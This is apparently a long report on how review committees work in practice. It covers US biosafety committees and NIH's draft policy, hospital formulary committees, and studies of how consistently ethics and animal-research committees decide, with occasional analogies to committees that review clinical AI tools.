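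Strobel held the university's only endowed research chair. He first called the release "civil disobedience", saying that he had not wanted the review to disrupt his schedule, and later admitted that he had been wrong. The committee concluded that the EPA's rules applied but that NIH's guidelines probably did not, because the bacterium did not seem to contain recombinant DNA. The committee called for strict sanctions. Strobel destroyed the trees, the university's president reprimanded him, and the EPA told him that any new application would need a co-sponsor and the committee's prior review. The committee's chair thought this was too lenient. Although the experiment was low-risk, he worried that researchers would start deciding for themselves which experiments needed a review.

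GAO's other figures suggest that this could easily have happened elsewhere. Among the chairs, 35% in the public sector and 26% in the private sector thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing approval was going on without their committee's knowledge. GAO also had a list of 25 universities where, in 1984, at least one researcher was considering a release within five years. The chairs at 16 of them said they had reviewed no such proposals and expected none in the next two years. Some of the researchers had probably dropped or postponed their plans, but it seems unlikely that all had.

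### Requests for minutes

In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, faxed 390 committees to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings, as Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) recounts. NIH's guidelines required the committees to provide these minutes on request.

*Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005), in the Chronicle of Higher Education, reported that 82% of public universities and 79% of private ones replied to Hammond's request, but only 45% of biotechnology companies did. About two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes that showed the committee reviewing research. Hammond already thought oversight was too weak. Some biosafety officers resented his request, and one vowed to answer only if NIH ordered it, so a missing reply isn't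 good evidence that a committee did nothing.

Minutes could also be missing for several reasons. Tulane University's committee had done its business by telephone and email until 2004. The Medical College of Wisconsin said that its committee had reviewed 222 research plans in three and a half years, but its only records of those reviews were approval letters. The Medical College of Georgia had left research plans out of its minutes to protect the researchers' identities. At the University of Hawaii, a biosafety officer sent minutes of two meetings and later admitted having written them from memory for Hammond. The Georgia committee may have discussed the plans very well. Outsiders could not tell whether the Wisconsin committee had discussed anything, and approval by email gives people few chances to combine what they know.

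Hammond and Field gave conflicting accounts of Utah State University's committee. Hammond told Undark that it had not met for ten years and perhaps never had, and that the university had no record of any meeting. According to Field, the university had sent him minutes from February 2004 and a list of the projects the committee had approved between 1998 and 2003. The February meeting took place after Hammond sent his first faxes, so his criticism may still be fair for the earlier years.

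Hammond tried again in 2006, this time asking for three years of minutes. The Sunshine Project (2006) gave committees about six weeks to reply and warned that it would complain to NIH about any that did not. From the responses, Hammond picked out 100 institutions with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or above, the two highest of four containment levels (*Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, 2007). He then searched public databases for federal grants that seemed to need such a laboratory and looked for each grant in the minutes.

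Hammond told Congress that he could confirm review of all the relevant grants at only 2 of the 100 institutions. But 32 of the 100 had no relevant grants in the databases for him to check. Among the other 68, the minutes covered every grant at 2, at least half at 11, fewer than half at 28 and none at 27. This is still a poor record, but vague minutes may be part of the explanation, since 73% of the institutions did not routinely name the organisms they were discussing. A committee could have examined an anthrax project carefully and left nothing in its minutes that Hammond could match to the grant.

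More recently, a reporter for Undark made a smaller attempt, asking eight institutions in and around New York City for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent them with an invitation, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. The reporter watched three meetings, where discussion was brisk. At Columbia University, a community member with clinical research experience questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had adequate procedures for keeping them apart. Outside members are supposed to raise such questions, but these committees had agreed to admit a journalist and may not be typical.

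Institutions must now publish the minutes of any meeting held since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. This should make it much easier to find out which committees meet, and somewhat easier to see what they discuss.

### Later surveys

Researchers surveyed hundreds of biosafety committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of those that replied broke NIH's rules by not training their members, and many did so by allowing research to proceed without input from the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. Undark does not give the response rates, so this count cannot be converted into a share of all institutions. Committees that neglect the rules are probably less likely to answer a survey about them, which would make the results understate the problem.

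Staffing is one possible reason for such lapses. In Johnson and Dobos's 2019 survey, *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 86% for the animal-research committee and 85% for the human-research board. Biosafety committees may have fewer proposals to handle, so the gap does not prove that they are understaffed. But most had also taken on reviewing biological hazards that NIH's guidelines did not cover.

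*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent survey, covered individual staff rather than committees. It went to 1,096 people who either belonged to the biosafety profession's main association or were the listed contact for a committee. The survey received 541 full or partial responses (49%) and kept the 520 from people working in the United States. Many people skipped questions, and more than half did not state their education or experience. Several respondents could have worked at the same institution, so the percentages do not describe institutions directly.

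Of the 392 respondents who gave the number of biosafety and biosecurity staff at their workplace, 87 (22%) reported one or none, while 137 reported five or more. The survey mainly covered dual-use research, meaning work whose results could be misused to cause harm. Institutions with larger teams were more likely to do such research and had more effective ways of reporting violations, such as anonymous hotlines. This doesn't show that hiring more staff improves oversight, because a large research university is likely to have more staff, more research and more ways to report violations. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper based on surveys, interviews and workshops, also describes US biosafety practice as uneven and heavily dependent on each institution's resources and expertise.

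### What practitioners say makes committees work

People who have served on these committees often accept the criticism but think a committed chair and a supportive institution can fix most of the problems. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined Virginia Tech's committee in 2007. NIH soon found that the committee was not working properly and made its members re-examine all the relevant research on campus. Adelman later became its chair. He told Undark that he read proposals of 50 to 100 pages and gave each to members who knew the subject. If nobody at the university knew the organism or method, he found a reviewer at another institution. The committee then considered the researcher's experience, training and laboratory.

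This division of labour is sensible because an outside specialist can judge an unfamiliar virus from a written proposal, while the local members know the laboratory and the people in it.

The work was also awkward for Adelman because he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work fell short, and he did not yet have tenure, which depended partly on senior colleagues' approval. Some of these conversations became confrontational. He concluded that committees can be effective if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university. His experience is good evidence that a poor committee can improve. But NIH's intervention probably helped too, and one success does not show how many chairs would have persisted.

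ABSA International (2026), the association that represents biosafety professionals, has asked NIH to give biosafety committees authority and funding comparable to those of human- and animal-research committees. It also wants each committee's expertise to match the research at its institution. ABSA's members would benefit from bigger budgets, but its request is consistent with Johnson and Dobos's staffing figures. ABSA also asked for more local freedom in choosing community members, because limits on how far away they may live and NIH's view of what counts as a conflict of interest leave too few eligible volunteers.

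Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, told Undark that weak programmes are rare in her experience, because institutions know how much trouble a weak programme can cause. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thinks institutions have an incentive to keep oversight weak, because the institution that wants the research also appoints the committee that judges it. He would prefer an independent agency to enforce the rules by law. Ebright has served for 20 years on Rutgers' committee, which he says works well. Both views can be right if a committee's quality depends on its members, since an institution is free not to appoint or support good ones.

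### Why approval rates say little about judgement

Of the chairs who answered the 1987 survey's question about refusals, 93% in the public sector and 98% in the private sector said that their committees rarely or never denied approval to recombinant DNA research. Most committees also approved more than half of their proposals without changes.

Figures like these could come from a careless committee or from a careful one whose researchers consulted it early and submitted only sound proposals. Most of the research may also have been safe enough for the committee to make little difference. GAO called the field's safety record exemplary but did not credit the committees for it, noting that many scientists thought recombinant DNA no more dangerous than other laboratory work. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to review the same proposals independently or follow what happened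 after approval.

The few releases that committees reviewed had more varied outcomes. Almost none of the 13 committees involved could have had an ecologist, yet two had rejected at least one proposal and two had referred one to another body. However, these numbers are tiny, and nobody checked whether the rejected proposals were the dangerous ones.

Surveys of compliance have a similar weakness, because a committee can follow every rule and still misjudge an experiment. The rules can also be stricter than necessary. The violations counted in the surveys from 2002 to 2010 included approvals without full committee input, some of which NIH's draft policy would allow.

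### NIH's 2026 draft policy

NIH's draft policy of August 2026 would match reviewers more closely to the risk of each experiment. It would take effect six months after the agency publishes a final version. The table uses NIH's risk groups, which run from 1 (organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill) to 4 (the most dangerous).

| Examples of research | Who must approve it first |
|---|---|
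| New or emerging agents, or ones that can pass from animals to people, with no recommended containment level | NIH and the full committee |
| First requests to study a group 3 or 4 agent under weaker containment | NIH and the full committee |
| Natural group 3 and 4 agents, and most genetically modified organisms | The full committee |
| Natural group 2 agents, modified group 1 agents and well-characterised cell lines | One member or a small group |

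In the top rows, technical and local reviewers divide the work. A committee that receives a proposal for an unfamiliar virus has to send NIH its own risk assessment and the supporting data, and cannot approve the work until NIH has set a level of containment. The committee may then require stricter precautions but may not allow weaker ones. NIH gives the committee this power partly because of its "local knowledge of facilities features and personnel capacities". For example, the committee is more likely than a national expert to know whether the laboratory's ventilation keeps failing, though the expert may know more about the virus.

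NIH would also publish its decisions to allow weaker containment for group 3 and 4 agents. Once it has approved a lower containment level for an agent, other committees could approve similar work themselves. Institutions would not have to repeat the same technical analysis, but each would still check its own laboratory.

A reviewer who approved a low-risk proposal alone would have to notify the committee, which would record the approval in the minutes of its next meeting. ABSA had asked for each committee to set its own criteria for this quicker route, to reflect its members' expertise. NIH instead lists the eligible classes. A national list is easier to enforce, but it cannot account for a committee that has never handled a particular group 2 bacterium. A cautious reviewer could still send that case to the full committee.

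The draft also adds requirements for specific expertise. An institution that works at the two highest containment levels would need a biological safety officer as a voting member of its committee. This officer inspects laboratories and checks that researchers follow the conditions of approval, so the committee would hear from someone who regularly sees the site. A committee reviewing research on large animals that do not fit in sealed housing would need an expert in containing them.

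Research with gene drives would require both a safety officer and someone with expertise in ecological or environmental risk. A gene drive makes a genetic change more likely to pass to offspring than normal inheritance would, so the change can spread through a wild population. The committee could use a consultant for the ecological expertise if necessary. Consultants make expertise easier to find, especially for a small institution, but one brought in for a single proposal may not know the site or stay to see what happens.

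Approval would last at most three years, after which the researcher would have to submit a new application. Until then, the researcher would need approval before making any change that could affect the original risk assessment. Similarly, under some hospital frameworks, a new software version is a reason to reassess an AI tool. The requirement would do little to stop someone who, like Strobel, goes ahead without telling the committee, although the draft would require institutions to report to NIH any research done without approval.

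Committees would have to use a standard template for their minutes, post them online with reports of accidents, and keep both public for at least five years. If such records had existed in 2006, Hammond could have matched many more grants to reviews, and researchers could now compare how different committees handled similar proposals. Institutions could still remove confidential details, and a template can record that a discussion took place without showing whether anyone raised the key fact.

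The draft would not settle the question that prompted the 1987 survey, because it covers only laboratory research and explicitly excludes the deliberate release of organisms outdoors. It also leaves out genetically modified plants, some of which currently need a committee's approval, as NIH notes in its comparison with the existing rules. The ecological expert would therefore help judge what might happen if a gene-drive insect escaped from the laboratory, but the policy would not require a local committee to review a plan to release one on purpose.

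## Recordings and observation of formulary committees

Researchers in several countries have recorded or sat in on meetings of hospital formulary committees, which provides some direct evidence of how members combine knowledge of a drug with knowledge of their own hospital. The surveys and minutes available for biosafety committees can show that a committee met and what it decided, but little of what its members told each other.

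### How a drug gets onto the list

An intensive-care doctor who wants her hospital to stock a new sedative applies to the formulary committee, usually on a form that asks which patients need the drug and what evidence supports it. Committees differ in how much they ask for. *Management of Hospital Formularies in Ontario* (Burke, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) surveyed ten committees in one region of the province and found that six used a standard form and only four asked how the drug would affect the institution.

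A pharmacist then often writes a review of the evidence, called a drug monograph, for members to read before the meeting. Members seem to rely on it heavily. Spence (2018), in *A Comparison of Major Factors that Affect Hospital Formulary Decision-Making*, surveyed 30 people who had served on the committee of a large cancer hospital in Texas. Physicians, pharmacists and other prescribers all ranked the pharmacy staff's evaluation of the evidence as the most important factor in their decisions, above the opinions of expert physicians.

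In *Formulary Management Activities and Practice Implications*, Matlala, Gous and colleagues (2020) observed 26 meetings of 13 public-sector committees in Gauteng, South Africa. The chair or secretary introduced each request for a new drug, and the doctor who wanted it made the case if present. Members then asked questions and discussed the request before deciding. In Ontario, seven of the ten committees decided by majority vote and three by informal consensus.

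Some requests fail because of the evidence. At one Gauteng hospital, a reviewer told the committee that no paper clearly showed fewer deaths among pneumonia patients who received the proposed drug, and that a third of patients had bone pain. Another request failed even though the drug was fairly cheap, because its maker had not registered it for the disease in question and a registered alternative existed. A member asked who would take responsibility if a patient came to harm.

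A committee can approve a drug under a restricted listing, which means the hospital stocks it but limits who may prescribe it, for which patients or on which wards. *Formulary Reconciliation*, a paper on standardising drug lists, gives the example of tacrolimus, which prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. Any service may prescribe the ordinary form, but only the transplant, blood and cancer services may prescribe the long-acting one. A Gauteng committee reserved some drugs for high-risk patients in the operating theatre and for heart patients having certain procedures. It also approved a glaucoma drug for 20 patients a year and suggested that doctors report back on the patients' progress. Four of the Ontario committees gave some drugs probationary approval and reviewed them after three, six or twelve months.

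Sometimes a committee makes only part of the decision. When a drug was very expensive, some Gauteng committees confirmed the medical need and left the hospital's chief executive to decide whether to pay for it. Others asked doctors to write guidelines for a new drug's use before the drug was introduced, but did not say how detailed the guidelines should be.

Restrictions let a committee approve a drug for a few patients without opening it to everyone. Collao, Smith and Barber (2013), in *Selection of medicines in Chilean public hospitals*, found almost no restrictions in the hospitals they visited. Once a drug was on the list, any doctor could prescribe it. One chief pharmacist preferred to keep expensive drugs off the list and buy them case by case, because otherwise "everybody will start prescribing them". A committee that can only approve or refuse an AI tool would face a similar choice.

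### What members talk about

For Schiff, Tripathi and colleagues (2019), in *Drug formulary decision-making*, researchers recorded three committees for a year. At 26 meetings, the committees discussed 24 drugs that someone wanted to add. The researchers transcribed these discussions, divided them into 1,093 segments and sorted the segments into seven categories:

- evidence that the hospital needs the drug
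- how well the drug works, and for which conditions
- safety
- potential for misuse
- cost
- the committee's own decision-making
- the practicalities of using the drug at that hospital

Discussion of each drug averaged about 46 segments, though the time spent on each issue varied widely from drug to drug. Overall, members talked most about how well the drugs worked, followed by need, local practicalities and cost, with some variation between sites. All three committees spent roughly half as much time on safety as on efficacy, and substantially more time on the logistics of using the drugs than on safety.

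The researchers found no systematic approach at any of the three sites. The topics depended on the drug and on what members happened to raise, and some discussions strayed into side issues. Some of this variety is reasonable, because a cheap antibiotic and an expensive cancer drug raise different questions. It would be more worrying if a committee asked about kidney damage for one drug but forgot to ask about it for a similar one.

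The researchers may have expected this result. Gordon Schiff and three of his co-authors had already written in *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making* (Schiff, Galanter and colleagues, 2012) that the discussions they had seen were often "subjective, unsystematic, and incomplete". Any such expectation is more likely to have influenced the overall verdict than the counts of topics, which came from transcripts.

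### Does logistics crowd out safety?

Committees spend more time on how to use a drug than on whether it is safe, and this may be reasonable. By the time a committee meets, a regulator has usually reviewed the drug's safety, and the pharmacist's review may have summarised the side effects. But nobody outside the hospital has considered the questions that only members can answer, such as who will prepare the drug at night or whether the ward has enough pumps.

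The two categories also overlap. One district committee in Gauteng removed injectable phenytoin, a drug for seizures, from its primary-care clinics because patients need monitoring while they receive it. The committee thought clinics should use other drugs, while hospitals, which could monitor patients, could keep using phenytoin. A researcher could count this discussion as logistics or as safety. Finding this kind of fault takes knowledge of both the drug's risks, which are in any reference book, and the clinic's equipment, which is not.

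Practical details can also change a judgement about cost. Another Gauteng committee compared two drugs that dissolve blood clots. Actilyse was slightly cheaper per vial, but Metalyse needed no infusion pump or drip set, so a speaker concluded that Metalyse would be much cheaper overall.

These cases come from committees other than the ones Schiff recorded, whose talk about logistics may have included a good deal of routine administration. Committees also have reasons not to leave safety to the regulator. Schiff and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that many side effects appear only after a drug has been in use for five to ten years. A hospital may also treat older or sicker patients than those in the trials.

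The amount of talk is a poor measure of a discussion's quality. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that a short safety discussion may be enough if someone raises the right point. Researchers would learn more by listing the important safety questions for each drug in advance and then checking the recording to see whether anyone asked them.

On balance, the time spent on logistics looks more like members applying their contextual knowledge than a distraction. The lack of a routine is a bigger concern, because without one, members will discuss a local danger only if one of them happens to think of it.

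### What counts as evidence

*What constitutes evidence in hospital new drug decision making?* (Jenkings and Barber, 2004) draws on observation and recordings of the committees of two UK general hospitals. Members usually began with the scientific evidence and then turned to cost. This was often not enough to reach a decision that the hospital could put into practice, so they also estimated what would happen if they approved the drug, based on whether local doctors were already prescribing it, what other hospitals had decided, whether patients were asking for it and how the drug company was promoting it. They also considered clinicians' excitement and the applicant's personality.

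Some of this is useful local knowledge. A trial can show that a drug works in a certain kind of patient, but not how many other patients will receive it once the hospital stocks it. Doctors may well prescribe a drug more widely than the committee intends if they are excited about it and the company is promoting it heavily. But this knowledge misleads members if they treat a colleague's enthusiasm as evidence that the drug works.

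Local knowledge influenced the decisions, but members explained them in scientific terms, which makes the local reasons harder to check later. Suppose an AI committee rejects the sepsis program because the night staff cannot answer more alarms, but writes in its minutes that the evidence of accuracy was insufficient. If the hospital later hires more nurses, nobody reading the minutes will know that the main objection no longer applies.

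Jenkings and Barber (2006), in *Same evidence, different meanings*, also followed two committees that were considering clopidogrel, a drug that helps to prevent blood clots. The same clinical study led to different discussions at the two hospitals, partly because members had different local concerns, which a local committee is meant to consider. The discussions also differed because members encountered the study in different forms. This is harder to justify, because a hospital's patients are the same whatever document the committee reads.

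### Deferring to specialists

A committee can have the right people and still fail to use what they know. Collao and colleagues interviewed staff at seven large public hospitals in Chile in 2008, including nine committee members and 41 ward doctors. Committee members said that the evidence was often hard to apply to Chilean conditions. They also did not feel able to challenge specialists in other fields. As a result, they mostly discussed cost, because anyone could have an opinion on it.

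The members may have been too modest. A heart specialist can ask whether the patients in a cancer trial were like the hospital's own without knowing as much as a cancer specialist. Asking this takes some of the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans describe, which a committee could teach. Without it, specialists added to the committee may speak only about their own requests. One Chilean hospital had stopped inviting all its department heads because, according to its chief pharmacist, they came "only to ask for medicines".

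The specialists' evidence was not always good enough to deserve this deference. One committee member called it "very weak", and some pharmacists claimed that doctors had justified requests by saying "because I need it". *Sustainability in health care by allocating resources effectively (SHARE) 3* describes committees in an Australian health service that also tended to take expertise on trust. All of them thought research evidence was important, but only one required members to look for it and explicitly considered its quality. Some people explained that their committee had "experts who know the evidence".

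It helps if committee members can tell what expertise they lack. At one Gauteng hospital, a member pointed out that the committee was looking only at the price of drugs. The member suggested that a health economist might find that paying for a drug was cheaper than treating the heart failure that patients would otherwise develop.

In Chile, the committees also had little influence over what doctors prescribed. A doctor who wanted a drug that was not on the list could request an exceptional purchase, which a senior medical manager usually approved within a day. One chief pharmacist recalled eight applications to the committee in 2007 and more than 2,000 exceptional purchases. These figures are not directly comparable, since one application could make a drug available to every patient, while doctors could request exceptional purchases of the same drug many times. When doctors requested a drug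 too often, the committee would add it to the list without discussing the evidence. Only 16 of the 41 doctors knew of a policy involving a committee.

Collao and colleagues invited 14 hospitals and suspected that those with less active committees were less likely to take part. Committees elsewhere in Chile may therefore have been doing worse.

### Conflicts of interest

Deferring to an expert is riskier when the expert, or someone the expert depends on, has an interest in the decision. All the applicants and pharmacists interviewed in Chile named drug-company representatives as a source of scientific articles, and one chief pharmacist called the representatives "very useful". The articles may have been sound, but a representative has little reason to bring articles that show a rival drug working better. If members defer to a specialist who relies on these articles, the company has effectively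 chosen the committee's evidence.

Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could deprive the committee of the people who know the drug best, such as a doctor who helped run its trials. Voting members of the formulary committee at UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, declare their interests every year. Those with a conflict are asked not to vote but may join the discussion once they have disclosed it.

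Having an expert speak first and then abstain keeps their knowledge available, but it may not limit their influence much. If the other members don't feel able to disagree, the expert can still decide the outcome. An independent pharmacist's review gives the other members something to check the expert's claims against. An AI committee should probably arrange something similar when the person who best understands a tool also helped to build it.

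A conflict of interest can arise without a drug company's involvement. Schiff and colleagues suggested in 2012 that committees also ask whether members want to please a doctor who brings in a lot of income. A pharmacist employed by the hospital may be independent of the manufacturer and still feel this pressure.

### A checklist for the discussion

The 2012 paper offered a checklist of 48 questions to make discussions more consistent. The checklist's developers included the chairs of two formulary committees, five pharmacists, two economists and a former drug sales representative. They collected questions that often came up at the two committees' meetings and refined the list over two years. The questions fall under six headings: need, efficacy, safety, potential for misuse, cost, and the quality of the committee's information and process.

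Members should ask several questions that they can answer only by combining technical and local knowledge. These include whether the patients in the trials resembled their own, what monitoring the drug requires and how likely local staff are to carry it out. They also include which clinicians may use the drug and where, and whether any restrictions would work in practice.

The checklist puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to add the drug. Schiff and colleagues anticipated the objection that this is unfair to new drugs, and replied that manufacturers already have a duty to produce evidence of safety and effectiveness. They accepted that doctors underuse some good drugs, but noted that many of these are cheap generics already on the list. Their answer is fair for a drug that resembles existing ones, but less convincing for the first effective treatment for a disease, where waiting for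 more evidence could also harm patients.

A committee could not work through 48 questions for every drug in a meeting, and the developers did not expect it to. They suggested that a pharmacist investigate many of the questions beforehand. Some would have no good answer, which would at least show members where the evidence was limited.

The recordings suggest that the checklist would be better with a heading for the practicalities of using a drug locally. This topic took up the third-largest share of the discussion in the 2019 study, and it is the only one of the study's seven categories without a closely matching heading. The checklist covers parts of it in questions about storage, monitoring and restrictions. A version for AI tools would probably need such a heading too, because how well a tool works depends heavily on when data arrive and who responds to the output.

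There is no good evidence yet that the checklist improves decisions. A press release from the University of Illinois at Chicago, *New Tool Helps Decide Best Drugs to Place on Formulary Lists*, described it as "tested at two teaching hospitals". But *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making* states that nobody had systematically evaluated its effects on discussions, decisions or patients. The developers had checked only that the questions were clear, useful and complete.

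Schoenenberger (2022) developed and piloted a 60-item tool for assessing how well formulary committees operate, including their membership, meetings and decision-making. The tool could help a committee find gaps in its procedures, but a committee with good procedures may still choose the wrong drugs.

### Central review with local decisions

A health system could have one expert group review the evidence and let hospitals decide how to use it, instead of making every committee better at judging trials. The Ontario survey shows why this is attractive. The ten committees completed about 58 reviews a year, which took their members about 1,644 hours, or roughly 28 hours per review, and some of this work was duplicated. In 2010 and 2011, four committees reviewed the anti-clotting drug dabigatran for the same heart condition, and five reviewed a similar drug, rivaroxaban, for patients having orthopaedic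 surgery.

Of the 28 members who responded, 19 (68%) said their committee did not have enough clinical and economic expertise to make a fully informed decision on every request. They most often mentioned a lack of health economists, physician participation and people who could critically appraise evidence.

Members were more willing to share evidence than decisions. Twenty-six of the 28 respondents (93%) wanted national and provincial reviews to inform their hospital's choices, but only 18 (64%) thought a common regional formulary would be beneficial. Some worried that a central process would neglect local patients and priorities or treat small hospitals unfairly. More than half the respondents were pharmacists, who did most of the review work and so had the most to gain from sharing it.

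The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, began replacing more than 170 separate formularies with a national one in 1996, according to a handbook from its health service, VHA (2009). National staff also write criteria for the use of selected drugs, while each medical centre handles its own doctors' requests for drugs not on the list.

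*Variation in Formulary Management Practices Within the Department of Veterans Affairs* (Radomski, Good and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2011 survey of pharmacists and physicians on the local committees. Pharmacists from 107 of the 143 medical centres replied. All but one of these centres routinely used the national criteria to assess requests, and 76 never modified the criteria.

In practice, however, some hospitals applied the same national list more strictly than others. Pioglitazone, an unlisted diabetes drug, appeared on the normal ordering screen at only 58 centres. At eight centres, doctors could approve their own requests for rosuvastatin, an unlisted cholesterol drug, on a form or checkbox, while about a quarter of centres required a special request. Local control may have helped hospitals meet their patients' needs or let old habits continue. The survey cannot show which, because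 it did not link the procedures to prescribing or to patients' health.

Physicians and pharmacists also had very different impressions of how the system worked:

| Share who agreed | Physicians | Staff pharmacists | Pharmacy chiefs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctors here prescribe too many unlisted drugs | 12% | 44% | 47% |
| The restrictions make doctors jump through too many hoops | 25% | 3% | 5% |
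| Doctors try to switch new patients to listed cholesterol drugs | 94% | 73% | 65% |
| The approval process helps to ensure good care or safe drug use | 75% | 91% | 89% |

All these people sat on formulary committees, and the differences were similar when the researchers looked only at centres with more than one respondent. Sitting on the same committee evidently does not make people see their hospital the same way. Both groups may have been describing their own experience of switching accurately. A doctor remembers the effort of persuading patients to change drugs, while a pharmacist mostly sees the requests for patients who did not change. A committee could resolve the disagreement about switching by counting how many patients switched.

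A central group is better placed to find and appraise trials, analyse costs and avoid repeating work. It can also make practice more uniform. Cleveland Clinic's *Keys to developing a system wide pharmacy and therapeutics committee* reports that a unified system standardised how its hospitals dose and administer drugs. A central group can also act at all sites at once. *Dispensing of Ivermectin From Veterans Administration Pharmacies During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that VA pharmacies immediately dispensed less ivermectin, an ineffective treatment for COVID-19, when the VA restricted it.

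Local committees know more about their patients, staff and equipment, and about which restrictions doctors will follow. Sometimes local facts determine which drug is best, so the VA leaves the choice of certain antibiotics to its hospitals or regions. They are supposed to base the choice on laboratory tests of which drugs still work against local bacteria.

Central control can also override a reasonable local request. A district in Gauteng added an injectable painkiller at the request of its family doctors, but had to remove it because it was not on the national list for primary care. Central reviews are not always more rigorous, either. According to *The Role of Evidence in the Decision-Making Process of Selecting Essential Medicines*, people who helped update Tanzania's national treatment guidelines and medicines list acknowledged that nobody had prepared summaries of the evidence on safety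 and efficacy. They said they knew the evidence from clinical experience.

Hospitals could divide the review of AI tools in a similar way. A central group could examine the sepsis program's test data and discover that the program treats a missing blood test as normal. But if the group considers this harmless and sends hospitals only a favourable verdict, the nurses who know about the late laboratory van will never learn of the assumption. The central report would be more useful if it listed the program's assumptions, including those that seem harmless, so that each hospital could check them against conditions on its own wards.

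## Studies that send the same case to several reviewers

Formulary committees tend to discuss a local danger only if a member happens to think of it, so another committee with the same papers might well decide differently. Researchers have tested this with other kinds of committee by sending the same proposal to several of them and comparing their answers. If equally qualified committees disagree, the result depends partly on who sits on the committee.

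Disagreement also limits how often committees can be right. If two committees must approve or refuse each case, and the same answer is right for both, then one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 25% of cases, their average accuracy cannot exceed 87.5%. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two AI committees that both overlook the late laboratory van will make the same wrong decision about the sepsis program.

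### Agreement beyond chance

Committees that approve most proposals will often agree by chance. Suppose two committees each approve 80% of proposals, independently of each other. Both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of proposals and both refuse 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%.

Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

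Kappa is 0 when committees agree as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If the two committees agreed on 75% of proposals, and would agree on 68% by chance, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. The table shows what this would mean for 200 proposals.

| Of 200 proposals | By chance alone | With 75% agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both committees approve | 128 | 135 |
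| Both refuse | 8 | 15 |
| They disagree | 64 | 50 |

Each committee refuses 40 of the 200 proposals. If the two committees agree on 75% of the 200, each approves 25 of the 40 that the other refuses. A researcher whose proposal one committee had refused would therefore have a better than even chance with the other.

Kappa is hard to estimate when nearly every case gets the same answer. If two committees each approve 95% of proposals, they would agree on 90.5% of cases by chance. Observed agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of 0.16, while 94% gives 0.37, so agreeing on two extra cases in a hundred more than doubles kappa. Biosafety committees, whose chairs mostly say they rarely refuse anything, would have to review many shared cases to produce a reliable estimate.

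### Do committees reach the same verdict?

The best-known study of this kind, Plous and Herzog's *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (2001), had a bleak result. Plous and Herzog recruited a random sample of 50 US animal-research committees. Each committee sent in three proposals for research on animal behaviour that it had recently reviewed. Another participating committee then reviewed each of the 150 proposals again. According to the grant database Grantome, the original plan was to assign proposals to the outside committees at random.

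The committees could approve a proposal as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision or reject it. The decisions of the home and outside committees were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a proposal, the other usually approved it. *Reports and comments*, a 2001 summary in the journal Animal Welfare, adds that agreement was no better than chance, even for the most painful procedures.

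The outside committees tended to be harsher, and Plous and Herzog acknowledged that their method might partly explain the results. But harshness did not fully account for the results, because the two sets of verdicts were not strongly correlated. If every outside committee had been one grade stricter, the verdicts would seldom have matched but would still have been strongly correlated, since the proposals that the home committees liked best would also have done best with the outside committees.

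Two other features of the study could have lowered agreement. A committee's recent proposals probably include few terrible ones, and it is harder to agree on how to rank proposals of similar quality. The outside committees would also usually have known less about the laboratory and its staff. This matters more when an application is unclear, because the home committee may know enough to fill the gaps. Reviewers judged 61% of the proposals to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. Plous and Herzog suggested training reviewers and standardising the process, but clearer applications might help as much.

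A smaller British study kept the setting more nearly constant. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006), in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, gave 18 applications to all three research ethics committees (the British equivalent of human-research review boards) in one English health region. One committee made the actual decision on each application. The other two received it among their ordinary papers, not marked as part of the study, though members may sometimes have guessed. A committee could give a favourable opinion, an unfavourable one, or a provisional one pending changes or information, or it could declare the proposed research outside its remit.

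All three committees gave the same answer on 11 of the 18 applications. Angell and colleagues counted the only favourable opinion as provisional and found that pairs of committees agreed in 41 of 54 comparisons (76%), compared with the 66% expected by chance. This gave a kappa of 0.286 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.73), so the committees' true agreement could have been anything from no better than chance to fairly good.

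Ten of the 11 unanimous answers were provisional opinions, which commit a committee to little. The committees agreed much less on unfavourable opinions. Six applications received one from at least one committee, but only one application received one from all three. One committee gave five unfavourable opinions and the others gave two each, so an applicant's chances may have depended on which committee reviewed the application.

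### Concerns and conditions

Two committees can give the same verdict and still ask for very different changes. In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) note that earlier studies had found committees fairly consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons. They analysed the minutes of three exercises in which several English committees reviewed the same project. The first two projects in the table were part of an audit by the Health Research Authority, which oversees these committees. The researchers running the third project arranged the test themselves. In the table, provisional opinions count as acceptance for the first two projects, while the results for the third are the opinions after any correspondence.

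| Project | Committees | Accepted | Refused | Chance that two of the committees agree | Average share of a committee's concerns that were widely shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 | 6 | 49% | 23% |
| Boxes for babies who sleep beside their parents | 20 | 15 | 5 | 61% | 35% |
| Withholding feeds from premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 | 3 | 59% | 32% |

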